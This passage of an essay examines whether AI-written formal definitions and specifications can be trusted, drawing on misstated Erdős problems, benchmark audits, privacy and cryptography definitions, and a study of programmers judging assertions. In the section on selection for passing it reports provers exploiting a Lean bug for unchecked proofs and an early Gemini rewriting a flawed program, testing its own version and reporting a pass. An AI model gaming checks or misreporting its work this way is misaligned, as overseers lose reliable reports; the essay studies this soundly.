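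The printed version of problem 728 was plainly not the intended one. The task is to find whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a* and *b* are both bigger than some fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than a given multiple of log *n*. Setting *a* = *b* = *n* works for large *n*, because both products equal *n*!·*n*! and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by *n*, which is more than the required multiple of log *n*. The corrected statement also puts an upper limit on *a* + *b*, which excludes this answer for large *n*. In January 2026 Aristotle proved the corrected statement. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognized case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature. But for number 480, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalization,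 as the mathematical physicist John Carlos Baez recounts.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a Google DeepMind agent on all 353 Erdős problems that then had Lean statements. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and experts checked after each success that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture. The agent also exposed an ambiguity in two problems that use the word "density". The *natural density* of a set is the limit, as *N* grows, of the share of whole numbers up to *N* that belong to the set, but for some sets this limit does not exist. After the agent found proofs using natural density, the wording was changed to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other. The agent then solved the corrected versions too.

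A similar thing happened with a problem from Ben Green's list of open questions, about whether two families of functions on a group coincide. The agent settled the question for real-valued functions. Green then told the researchers he had meant complex-valued functions, and the agent verified a counterexample to that version.

AI provers solve a disproportionate share of misstated problems, because a misstatement often makes a problem easier. Suppose that 3 in 100 formal statements are too weak, and that a prover proves half of these but only 2.5% of the others, which is about the rate at which Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved Erdős problems. Then roughly 38% of the statements it proves are misstated. The real figure depends on the prover and the problems, but when the maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect what AI provers have proved or disproved in their collection, they mostly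 find misformalizations.

### How many formal statements are wrong

Formal Conjectures contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but the project has still had to correct 291 misformalizations. In 252 of these, the original text was clear and the translation into Lean was wrong. Another 23 came from unstated conventions in the text, such as that a question applies only to sufficiently large numbers. In the remaining 16, the original text was wrong, usually because someone had miscopied an older source.

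That count includes only the errors that somebody noticed, so it gives no error rate. A better indication comes from an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from those in the collection that aren't open conjectures. The audit found 14 that were unfaithful to their source, which *Formal Conjectures* treats as a lower bound. The sample included simple sanity checks as well as research results.

Older collections have similar flaws. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five benchmarks for AI provers and the modified copies in circulation, about 10,000 problems in all. Their software raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them it formally proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These totals overstate the number of separate errors because many of the copies contain the same problems.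 The software also cannot check whether a statement has the intended meaning, so it misses errors that can be found only by understanding the mathematics.

One error in ProverBench was present before any Lean code was written. The problem gives the general whole-number solution of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. For *n* = 1 this gives *x* = 2, *u* = 1 and *y* = 5, and the two sides of the equation come to 28 and 40. The formula has *x* and *u* swapped, and a faithful translation into Lean would have preserved the mistake.

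*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, reports the results of repeatedly checking 200 Lean statements. 22 statements needed one or two rounds of repair. After these repairs, none of the 200 had a serious fault, but 61 still had minor ones. As a further check, the team ran automated provers on the statements with right and wrong answers filled in, and the provers did not prove or refute any of them.

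These figures don't show whether people or AI systems write better formal statements, because the problems differ in difficulty, the reviewers apply different standards, and most of the recent contributors to Formal Conjectures write with AI help.

### Too weak, too strong and vacuous

A specification that is too weak accepts things it should reject. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. It had two conditions. Everything in the result must be in both lists, and the result must contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, just as one satisfied the faulty sorting specification. The repair is to change "if" to "if and only if":

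```
too weak:   if x is in the result, then x is in a and in b
corrected:  x is in the result if and only if x is in a and in b
```

A definition that is too strong rejects things it should accept. Formal Conjectures once had such a definition of *polynomial growth*. A group has polynomial growth if there are a finite set of generators and constants *C* and *d* such that the number of elements reachable in at most *n* steps never exceeds *C*·*n*ᵈ. The Lean definition required this for every *n*, including 0. In zero steps, one can reach only the starting point, so the count is 1, but *C*·0ᵈ is 0 unless *d* is 0. This forced *d* to be 0, which bounded the count by a constant, so only finite groups qualified. The corrected definition requires the bound only for *n* greater than 0.

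The effect of such an error on a theorem depends on where the definition appears. In 1981 Mikhail Gromov proved the deep result that every group with polynomial growth is *virtually nilpotent*, which means roughly that it is close to being commutative. With the faulty definition, this result would have been trivial, because every finite group is virtually nilpotent. The easily proved statement that the integers have polynomial growth would have been false. Similarly, if the definition of "corrigible" is too narrow, theorems of the form "every corrigible system is safe" become easier to prove and those of the form "this system is corrigible" become harder.

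A statement is *vacuous* if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerns a repeating sequence and its shortest period *N*. To express "shortest", the Lean version assumed that the sequence does not repeat with any period smaller than *N*. But every sequence repeats with period 0, since shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumption was therefore false for every sequence, and because anything follows from a false assumption, the proof did not depend on the problem's actual conclusion.

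Several of these mistakes happen because people forget to account for 0. Lean functions always return a value, so its libraries define 2 divided by 0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. Translating a textbook sentence into Lean word for word can therefore change its meaning without the translator noticing.

A harmless-sounding assumption can make a theorem vacuous in a subtler way. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a translation from Python into Lean preserves what each program does, but proves it only for programs that eventually stop. If the programs of interest might run forever, the theorem may be nearly useless, and readers will miss this unless they notice a single clause.

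A weak specification can still be useful. Lahiri arranges specifications on a spectrum from partial to complete. The spectrum starts with individual tests, such as "for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], return [2,3]", followed by assertions that a program checks as it runs, and then logical conditions that software can prove for all inputs. It ends with specialized languages in which the specification is so complete that a tool can generate the program from it. In one set of real bugs from large Java projects, partial specifications written by language models caught one bug in eight. Partial specifications do harm when people mistake them for complete ones. A theorem that an AI system never misreports its own actions would be useful, as long as nobody presented it as a proof that the system is honest.

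### Tests as feedback, and what they miss

Tests can measure how strong or weak a specification is. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* on a set of tests if it accepts every right output, and measures *completeness* by the share of altered, wrong outputs that it rejects. For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the weak specification accepts the right answer, [2,3]. It rejects the wrong answers [2,5] and [2,3,3] but accepts [2] and the empty list, which are also wrong, so its completeness is one half. The corrected version rejects all four. In the evaluation where the weak specification was found, automated checks of this kind found five errors that human labellers had missed.

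The altered outputs have to resemble mistakes that people or AI systems make. If [2,5] had been the only wrong answer tried, the weak specification would have had a perfect score.

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used tests to train AI models to write specifications in Lean. Experts write such specifications slowly, and two earlier benchmarks that rely on expert-written ones, Verina and Clever, contain only 189 and 161 problems. Tests are easy to produce, but Lean often can't run a specification on a test case, because the specification may refer to infinitely many numbers. Earlier systems turned each test into a small theorem and, if they found no proof, left the case undecided or asked a language model to decide.

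Wang and colleagues had the AI write the condition on outputs twice, once to define a right answer and once in a form Lean can calculate. Suppose the task is to find *k*, the square root of *n* rounded down. The first version requires that *k*² is at most *n* and that no larger number has a square that is at most *n*. The second requires that *k*² is at most *n* and that (*k* + 1)² is greater than *n*. Lean can run the second version on any number of tests, and a proof that the two versions agree extends the results to the first.

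The researchers started from 3,109 exercises on the programming site LeetCode and fixed the test cases before generating anything, taking the correct outputs from known solutions. One language model, Kimi-K3, wrote and repaired the specifications, while two DeepSeek models did the planning and judging. The judges checked for faults that tests might miss, such as a specification that merely restates an algorithm. About a third of the problems passed every stage on the first attempt, and repairs raised the total to 3,037.

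After further training with rewards from the tests and judges, a 27-billion-parameter model produced at least one accepted specification in four attempts for 84.3% of the test problems, up from 14.3%. It outperformed every frontier model in the comparison. On Verina, which uses problems from outside the training data, its score rose from 21.9% to 90.5%. A specification was accepted if the tests and judges found no fault in it, so the scores don't count errors that both missed.

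The researchers looked for those errors separately in the specifications they had generated for training and testing. When they tried to prove that the two versions of each condition agreed, they found errors in 31 of the 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and judges. Most of the errors were in the version that Lean never runs. People then checked 300 problems against the original descriptions and found errors in 21. An attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more, bringing the total to 22, or about 7%. The review covered both programs and specifications, so some of these errors may be in the programs.

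In nine of the 300 problems, both versions of the condition contained the same misunderstanding. Proving that the two versions agree cannot reveal this error. If the exercise on square roots had asked for the nearest whole number, for example, and the AI had taken it to mean rounding down, both of its conditions would require rounding down and would therefore agree. Tests with *n* equal to 10, 16 or 26 would also pass, because both readings give the same answers for these numbers. A test with *n* = 8 would catch the error, since the nearest whole number is 3 and rounding down gives 2. But whoever chose the tests would have to include such a case and know the right answer.

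An error rate of 7% is low for work of this kind, largely because of the tests. But it would be a poor basis for a safety guarantee, particularly if the remaining errors were missed because they were hard to see.

### Honest mistakes and selection for passing

The person who forgot about 0 in the definition of polynomial growth gained nothing from it. Honest mistakes like this should not consistently make statements easier to prove, and the audit of 100 statements fits that pattern. Of the 14 unfaithful statements, seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than they should have been. If the authors had been selecting statements for how easy they were to prove, nearly all the unfaithful ones would have been too weak.

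Provers select in this way because their search stops at the first proof that works, and training can strengthen the tendency. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. The researchers conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

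When someone else writes the statement, the prover can exploit only errors already in it. The risk is greater when one AI system both writes the statement and gets credit for the proof, because it can simplify what it was supposed to verify. Engineers once gave an early version of Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate flaw and asked for a test of it. The model rewrote the program without the flaw, ran the test on its own version and reported that it had passed. The test therefore could not reveal bugs in the original program.

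Wang and colleagues' method includes several precautions against this. The test cases don't change once generation starts. The AI writes the specification before the program, so it can't tailor the specification to an existing program. When a part fails, the AI may revise only that part, which stops it from weakening an accepted specification to make a later stage pass. After training, the two versions of the condition agreed in 99.2% of the models' accepted outputs, so the models had not learned to pass the tests by writing two conditions with different meanings. Shared misreadings could still have become more common, because training might also reward them if the tests and judges missed them.

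Some Lean users take the simplest precaution and write the statement of the main theorem themselves. They still make mistakes, but they can hope the mistakes are random. Having an AI search for definitions removes this protection, because the AI then writes the statement.

### From Erdős problems to honesty

Much of this experience applies to alignment, since definitions of corrigibility can also be too weak, too strong or vacuous, and theorists can use the same easy checks. Formal Conjectures encourages contributors to accompany a new definition with proofs of simple facts that ought to hold, and more than a third of its statements serve this purpose. One such fact, "the integers have polynomial growth", would have exposed the faulty definition. Tsoukalas and colleagues used a similar check when Gemini translated 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture,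 their agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproven.

Trying to formalize a question or prove an answer can also improve the question. Mathematicians who tried to formalize Erdős problem 978, about the values of polynomials, found that the original wording needed several extra conditions, and Bloom's website now includes them. Proof attempts could similarly help theorists discover what they mean by "manipulation".

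These error rates don't carry over to alignment theory, because mistakes are easier to identify in mathematics and programming exercises. Green could tell the researchers that he had meant complex numbers, and Bloom could look up the 1996 paper. The LeetCode exercises came with working solutions, which determined the right output for every test. Once someone points out that 1 was on the list, or that *n* could be 0, nearly every expert agrees about what went wrong. Nobody has a comparable solution for honesty, and theorists may not agree on which cases are counterexamples.

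Lahiri distinguishes autoformalization from writing specifications for software. Autoformalization, in his usage, translates a text that is already complete, so a translation can be faithful or unfaithful to it. Most requests for software are incomplete, and only the user can say whether a specification is right. For example, "Remove the duplicates from this list" might mean keeping one copy of each repeated item or dropping repeated items altogether. A request to define corrigibility is also incomplete, but no single user can settle what it means, since the definition is supposed to capture what people in general mean.

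When an AI system solves a decades-old problem in a few lines, mathematicians suspect that the formal statement misstates the problem, and for the Erdős problems they have often been right. Alignment theorists lack this warning sign because nobody knows how hard it should be to prove that a given design is honest. If a prover did it in ten minutes, the design might be good, or the definition of honesty might accept almost any design.

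## Is a definition easier to check than to find?

A DeepMind agent answered the wrong version of a question from Ben Green's list of unsolved problems, and Green was able to tell the researchers so. People can often judge work that they could not have produced. This is the main reply to the objection that letting AI choose definitions means trusting its judgment. If theorists can recognize an adequate definition of honesty, it matters much less how the AI found it.

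### Recognizing other people's ideas

Science depends on people being able to check ideas they couldn't have found themselves. Very few physicists could have come up with general relativity, but thousands have studied it and convinced themselves that it improves on Newton's theory of gravity. A mathematician may take ten years to find a proof that a student can follow in an afternoon. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but people can quickly see whether it works.

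Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argues that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce. He points out that professional sport exists only because spectators can tell who is playing well without being able to play well themselves. People choose smartphones they could never build. A programmer who has missed a bug can usually confirm it once someone points to the faulty line and an input that triggers it. Leike accepts some exceptions, especially in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

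He then asks what would follow if alignment research were an exception too. Anyone who had a good idea would struggle to communicate it, because other people would find it as hard to judge the idea as to come up with it. There would be no progress until everyone thought of the same thing independently. Kosoy makes a similar point in her review of Wentworth's post on outsourcing. She thinks the post doesn't fully address the principle that ideas are easier to check than to find. If the principle were mostly false, she writes, someone who had completely solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution, which she doesn't believe is the case.

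This is a strong argument against the extreme view that people can't tell good research from bad. It gives less support to any particular definition, because correct ideas can often lose to incorrect ones even when they have an advantage. In the 2022 debate over Leike's proposal to automate alignment research, one critic expected people to be persuaded too easily, because they readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. The critic added that formalizing an argument would not help much, because people would still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match the ones they care about.

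Leike acknowledges that AI systems might exploit this, and he considers knowing which proposals people can evaluate a core difficulty. He also doubts that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good, although people have long been evaluating them. Carlsmith also puts evaluation first in his survey of how automated alignment research could fail, even when the AI systems aren't working against anyone.

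### Halting programs and piles of sand

The idea that checking is easier than finding gets some of its appeal from computer science. *NP* is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and *P* is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that their solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

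In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems with easily checked solutions, so the belief about P and NP implies only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. This is easy, since a program that prints one word and stops is enough. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program halts.

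One commenter illustrates the question with the task of making a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile that clearly qualifies is easy, but checking someone else's pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means. However, a client who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a client who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, can ask for another. A second commenter suggests demanding a proof along with the program and rejecting any proof that is too hard to follow.

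Theorists could adopt this policy for definitions by rejecting any candidate that they don't fully understand. It would eliminate many bad definitions, and probably some good ones. Wentworth answers that the policy works for cases that look borderline, but an adversary will look for cases that seem clear and are not, like a 12-inch pile with a bucket hidden under the sand. The worry is therefore a bad definition that theorists wrongly think they fully understand.

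He adds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. The first commenter replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation requires only a reasonable chance of catching a fault. Finding a security hole in a program may be very hard, but confirming one that someone else has found is usually easy. The commenter had looked at entries from a competition in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks once someone pointed them out.

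Wentworth considers this weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice a flaw they couldn't recognize even after an explanation. The commenter suggests looking for flaws of intermediate difficulty, which take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. If such flaws are rare, unrecognizable ones presumably are too. And when people disagree about a security hole, whoever claims to have found it can settle the matter by breaking into the system. Disputes about definitions can't be settled this way. If a theorist says a definition of deception wrongly excludes some case, a computer may be able to confirm that the definition excludes it, but only people can judge whether the case is deceptive.

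Wentworth thinks this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between his views on AI and Paul Christiano's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he considers the things in his house, such as his chair, keyboard and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects delegated alignment research to be bad for the same reason. A commenter reports the opposite, that popular products usually turn out to contain clever ideas the buyer hadn't appreciated.

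Defenders of Christiano's position object that a faulty refrigerator is relevant only if the buyer could build a better one more easily than notice the fault. They claim only that checking is easier than finding, which can be true even when checking is hard. This correction is fair, but it weakens the case for delegation, because a definition that would take a century to find and twenty years to check could not be checked in time by someone who needs it next year. Wentworth replies that delegation fails if even one property is both necessary for safety and hard to check.

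### A test that nobody can write down

Complexity theory can't settle this dispute, because every problem in NP comes with a formal test. A completed sudoku is correct if every row, column and block contains each digit once, and people who apply this test carefully will agree on the result. We have no such test for whether an AI system is honest, because the test would be the definition we are missing.

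Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best for him according to his long-term values. He says this problem is outside NP because he has no idea how to write a test for the right answer, even with a perfect simulation of himself to consult. Neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is the same as what he values in the long run. A commenter replies that the task isn't a problem in the technical sense. Some formal problems are too hard for any computer, but people can at least describe a slow procedure for solving them. Nobody can describe a procedure for choosing the refrigerator, so more computing power would not help.

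Wentworth says he could not check an AI system's formal proof that a particular refrigerator was the best one for him, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof makes correct assumptions about them. A theorist given a proof that a definition of honesty was adequate would have the same problem, because the proof would have to assume a formal description of what people mean by honesty.

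*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, includes an addendum about the OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. Its author expects that informal expert review will not keep up as AI systems produce more superhuman arguments, which makes formalization more important. Formalization would relieve people of checking proofs, but they would still have to check what the proofs are about. The author suspects that AI systems may never be able to take over this part completely, because knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human: "Wanting isn't obviously a thing you can outsource." People also misjudge what they want, as Wentworth's refrigerator example illustrates.

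The lack of a formal test for definitions undermines the halting example as much as the comparison with NP, since halting is also a formal property. It doesn't settle whether people are good at judging definitions. People judge many things without a formal test, such as whether a joke is funny or an essay is clear.

### One case against, every case for

A definition has to match the concept in every case, so one counterexample refutes it, but confirming it may require checking every case. Logic has a fully formal version of this asymmetry. Suppose someone claims that a formula with 30 variables, each of which can be true or false, is true however we set them. There are about a billion settings. To refute the claim, someone needs to present only one setting that makes the formula false, and anyone can check it in a minute. To confirm it, they may have to go through all billion, unless they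 find a shortcut such as a short proof. Problems of this kind, in which a short piece of evidence can establish a "no" but perhaps not a "yes", form the class *co-NP*. One commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of checking that an AI system's plan contains no hidden message. Seeing the plan doesn't make this easy, even if it contains no message.

Checking a definition can mean any of three tasks, which differ greatly in difficulty. Confirming a counterexample may take minutes. Finding one can take years, even when many clever people are looking. Showing that none exist requires an argument that covers every case, because no finite search can exhaust an unlimited domain. The everyday examples supporting Leike's view mostly involve the first task, but deciding whether a definition is good enough to build a safety guarantee on requires the third.

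Random testing can put an upper bound on how common counterexamples are. If a definition were wrong in 1 case in 1,000, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen cases would miss the error only about 5% of the time, so a theorist who finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. But the same test has only a 0.3% chance of exposing an error that affects 1 case in a million. It also can't detect errors in cases missing from the pool being sampled, such as those that arise only when a very capable system looks for loopholes.

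Another commenter on Wentworth's post raises a related difficulty with repairing faults as they are found. If an AI system reliably points out faults but can't be trusted when it reports none, people can go on making repairs forever without knowing when to stop. Each repair still helps because it removes a real fault. Whether the process converges depends on whether the repairs address only individual cases or also what makes those cases possible.

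### Definitions that failed and definitions that lasted

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief. On this definition, someone knows that it is raining if it is raining, they believe it is, and they have good reason to believe it. A. J. Ayer published one version in 1956 and Roderick Chisholm another in 1957. In 1963 Edmund Gettier refuted both in a three-page article. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers agree that it isn't knowledge.

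Bertrand Russell had published a very similar case in 1948, in which a man looks at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to show the right time. Russell used the case to show that true belief is not enough for knowledge. The man is also justified in trusting the clock, so the case refutes the longer definition as well, but philosophers did not generally see this until after Gettier's article.

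An obvious fix is to require that the belief not depend on a false one. This handles Smith, who relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. In 1976 Alvin Goldman published the case of Henry, who is driving through a district full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real barn. Henry doesn't seem to infer anything from a false belief, yet Goldman thought he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. Philosophers still disagree about whether he knows. People can confirm a counterexample quickly only when they agree about the case, and they tend to agree less as the cases become more contrived.

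Computer scientists had a similar experience defining privacy. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the medical record of the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous hospital data by matching it with a list of voters. The next year she and Pierangela Samarati proposed *k-anonymity*. A table meets this standard if every combination of identifying details, such as age, sex and postcode, is shared by at least *k* records. Applying the standard to the hospital data would have prevented the match. But if three men share the same details and all three have cancer, anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of them learns his diagnosis. Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues published this counterexample in 2006, eight years after the definition.

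They proposed that each group should also contain several different diagnoses. In 2007 Ninghui Li and colleagues pointed out that a group with a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer meets this requirement but still reveals that everyone in it has a stomach disease, so they required the mix of diagnoses in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. In 2008 Srivatsava Ganta and colleagues showed that this family of definitions fails when organizations publish overlapping data. If a patient is in a group with asthma, HIV and flu at one hospital, and in a group with HIV, diabetes and an ulcer at another, comparing the two groups reveals that he has HIV.

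Meanwhile, in 2006, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had taken a different approach, *differential privacy*. Instead of restricting what a published table looks like, they restricted how much any one person's record can affect what is published. A randomized procedure *M* satisfies the definition if, for any two databases *A* and *B* that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

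```
Pr[ M(A) is in S ]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[ M(B) is in S ]
```

With ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, whatever else an attacker knows. Two such releases together satisfy the definition with ε = 0.2, so the guarantee weakens gradually and doesn't fail outright as the guarantee did for the two hospitals. The definition's inventors understood that it has limits. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach, because removing any one person from the study would hardly change the finding. Someone who does consider it a breach will think the definition captures only part of what privacy means.

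In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined an encryption scheme as *semantically secure* if seeing an encrypted message doesn't let an attacker efficiently work out anything more about its content. This immediately excludes any public-key scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because an attacker who expects either "yes" or "no" could encrypt both words with the public key and see which one matches. Cryptographers still use the definition for attackers who only eavesdrop.

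Semantic security is an adequate definition for attackers who only listen, but it does not cover attackers who can do more, and engineers needed a definition that did. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke a widely used form of web encryption by sending a server large numbers of altered messages and observing which ones caused an error. Theorists had published stronger definitions for such attackers in the early 1990s, but the web protocol had not adopted them.

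Both lasting definitions refer to all attackers of some kind, or all possible outputs, instead of adding a clause for each known attack. They are true names in Wentworth's sense, or close to it. Their generality also made them easier to check. A reader could prove that differential privacy survives the attack on two hospitals without waiting for someone to try it. As with the definition of computation, though, a few famous successes can't show how often attempts to find such definitions succeed.

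Proving that a system meets a definition doesn't help people find a counterexample to the definition sooner. WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, includes a four-message handshake in which a device and a router agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved the handshake secure, in the sense that the key stays secret and each side knows who the other is. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it. When a device receives the third message, it installs the key and starts a counter so that it encrypts every packet differently. If the router doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third, so an attacker can block the fourth message to make the device reinstall the same key and reset its counter. The device then encrypts new packets exactly as it encrypted earlier ones, and an attacker who can guess the content of one packet can decrypt another.

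The attack doesn't contradict the 2005 proof, because the proof rules out an attacker learning the key, and this attacker never does. The formal definition of security omitted the requirement that a device not install the same key twice. Finding this omission took twelve years, even though the protocol is one of the most widely used in the world and most engineers could understand the omission within an hour of reading about it.

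Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) searched more systematically for bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that other researchers had formally verified. They found 16. None were in the protocols that the researchers had proved correct, which is good evidence that verification works. Most were where verified code relied on assumptions about unverified code, and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools.

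History therefore gives some support to both sides. One of Wentworth's opponents in the debate over Leike's proposal argued that robust formulations in mathematics and physics are much easier to recognize than to invent. Semantic security and differential privacy fit this description well, but the people who recognized them already knew a good deal about how definitions of secrecy and privacy go wrong. The critic who thought persuasion too easy guesses that designing AES, the encryption standard the US government adopted in 2001, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had put into learning to recognize a good cipher. If so, an AI system that did only the design work would have saved less than a tenth of the total effort.

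Anyone who finds an adequate definition and knows that it is adequate must have checked it, so checking can never take more work than finding in this full sense. The more useful question for a definition search is how much of the total work is checking. Checking is almost none of the work of solving a sudoku, whereas the definition of k-anonymity was ready in 1998 and most of the work of understanding its faults came later.

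### What reviewers notice in two minutes

Most evidence about checking concerns experts and takes decades to collect. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (July 2026) reported a controlled experiment on a much smaller version of the task. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge *postconditions*, short statements in code about what must be true of a program's output. Two-thirds were professional developers, and most participants had one to ten years of experience.

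The researchers took 26 short functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. For each function, they selected one correct and one incorrect postcondition written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, leaving out trivial ones. Each participant received ten functions, each with a description, the working code and one postcondition. Assuming the code was right, participants judged whether the postcondition accurately described what the function does. They also rated how complete the description was and how confident they were.

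One function returns the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*, in order and without duplicates. This is its incorrect postcondition, with the variables renamed:

```
assert result == sorted([x for x in a
                         if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

It looks reasonable, but it fails when *a* contains a duplicate. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the right answer is [1], whereas the postcondition requires [1,1]. Only 10% of the participants who judged it recognized that it was incorrect. For the correct postcondition of the same function, 92% gave the right verdict. This was the largest gap in the study, but the overall results also differed considerably:

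| | Correct postconditions | Incorrect postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants judged them correctly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time for a right verdict | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time for a wrong verdict | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants did about as well as chance on the incorrect postconditions, accepting 51% of them. If half of all postconditions are correct, these figures imply that a postcondition approved by a programmer has about a 59% chance of being correct, so approval adds little information. By comparison, the hypothetical expert panel that judged definitions of deception mistakenly accepted 5% of the inadequate ones.

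Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the postcondition was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Their experience with Python, writing assertions or language models did not predict their accuracy.

The researchers originally designed the study to test whether plain-English explanations help, and had registered the hypothesis that these would. But even comments that matched the postcondition exactly brought no significant improvement over having no comment. Comments that left out one of its requirements led to lower accuracy than exact ones, and made participants more confident than they were with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). This matters for a definition search because AI systems will normally present a candidate definition with an explanation, and a reader may approve the definition based on the explanation.

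Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions for five of the functions. This group did better, giving 11 wrong verdicts out of 50. They often compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause, which works well when a requirement is plainly missing. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, they worked through an example on which it would fail. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. People who suspect nothing may never start looking for a counterexample. It might help to ask reviewers to spend a fixed time trying to break every definition before they approve it, although the study did not test this.

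The study counted a postcondition as incorrect if it rejected at least one correct output, so the experiment mainly tested whether people notice specifications that are too strong. A definition of honesty that is too weak would usually be more dangerous, because systems that deceive people could satisfy it. The completeness ratings are the best evidence on whether people notice specifications that are too weak. For the correct postconditions, these ratings rose with an independent measure of how many bugs each one could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers see this as a sign that programmers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but if they do, it is weak.

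There are several reasons not to apply the numbers directly to alignment theorists. The participants came from US universities and software companies, received a $12 gift card, and typically spent about two minutes on each question. The researchers decided to compare correct and incorrect postconditions only after noticing the gap, so that comparison was exploratory. They also didn't measure how well the participants could write the postconditions themselves, so the study can't show whether checking was easier than writing.

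Theorists who review a definition of corrigibility will have more time, more expertise and a stronger motive to find mistakes than the programmers had. But the programmers could compare each postcondition with a description of the intended behaviour and with a working program, neither of which is available to the theorists.

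## Checking definitions with AI help

People reviewing a formal definition can have one AI system translate it back into English, a prover work out what follows from it, and another AI system look for cases it gets wrong. Each kind of help makes part of the checking easier, but each also relies at some point on a person or an AI system to judge what people mean.

### Back-translation

A theorist who struggles to read a page of Lean might show a language model her request and the formal text, and ask whether they match. Because the model has seen the request, it tends to read the intended meaning into the formal text. After reading "sort a list", for example, it might accept a specification that a program could satisfy by always returning an empty list.

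*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) divides the task between two models. The first is given only the formal text and describes in plain English what that text guarantees. The second compares that description with the request, without access to the formal text, and reports any difference in meaning. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array. The first model wrote that the result contained every element except the last, and the second reported that the specification removed an element from the wrong end.

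The researchers tested this on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a request and a formal text in one of four formal languages. They made each mismatched pair by changing one side of a correct pair, for example by altering a number or adding a negation. About a third of the pairs contain a harmless rewrite of the formal text, so a model can't score well just by noticing edits. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful texts accepted and the percentage of unfaithful ones rejected, so guessing would score 50.

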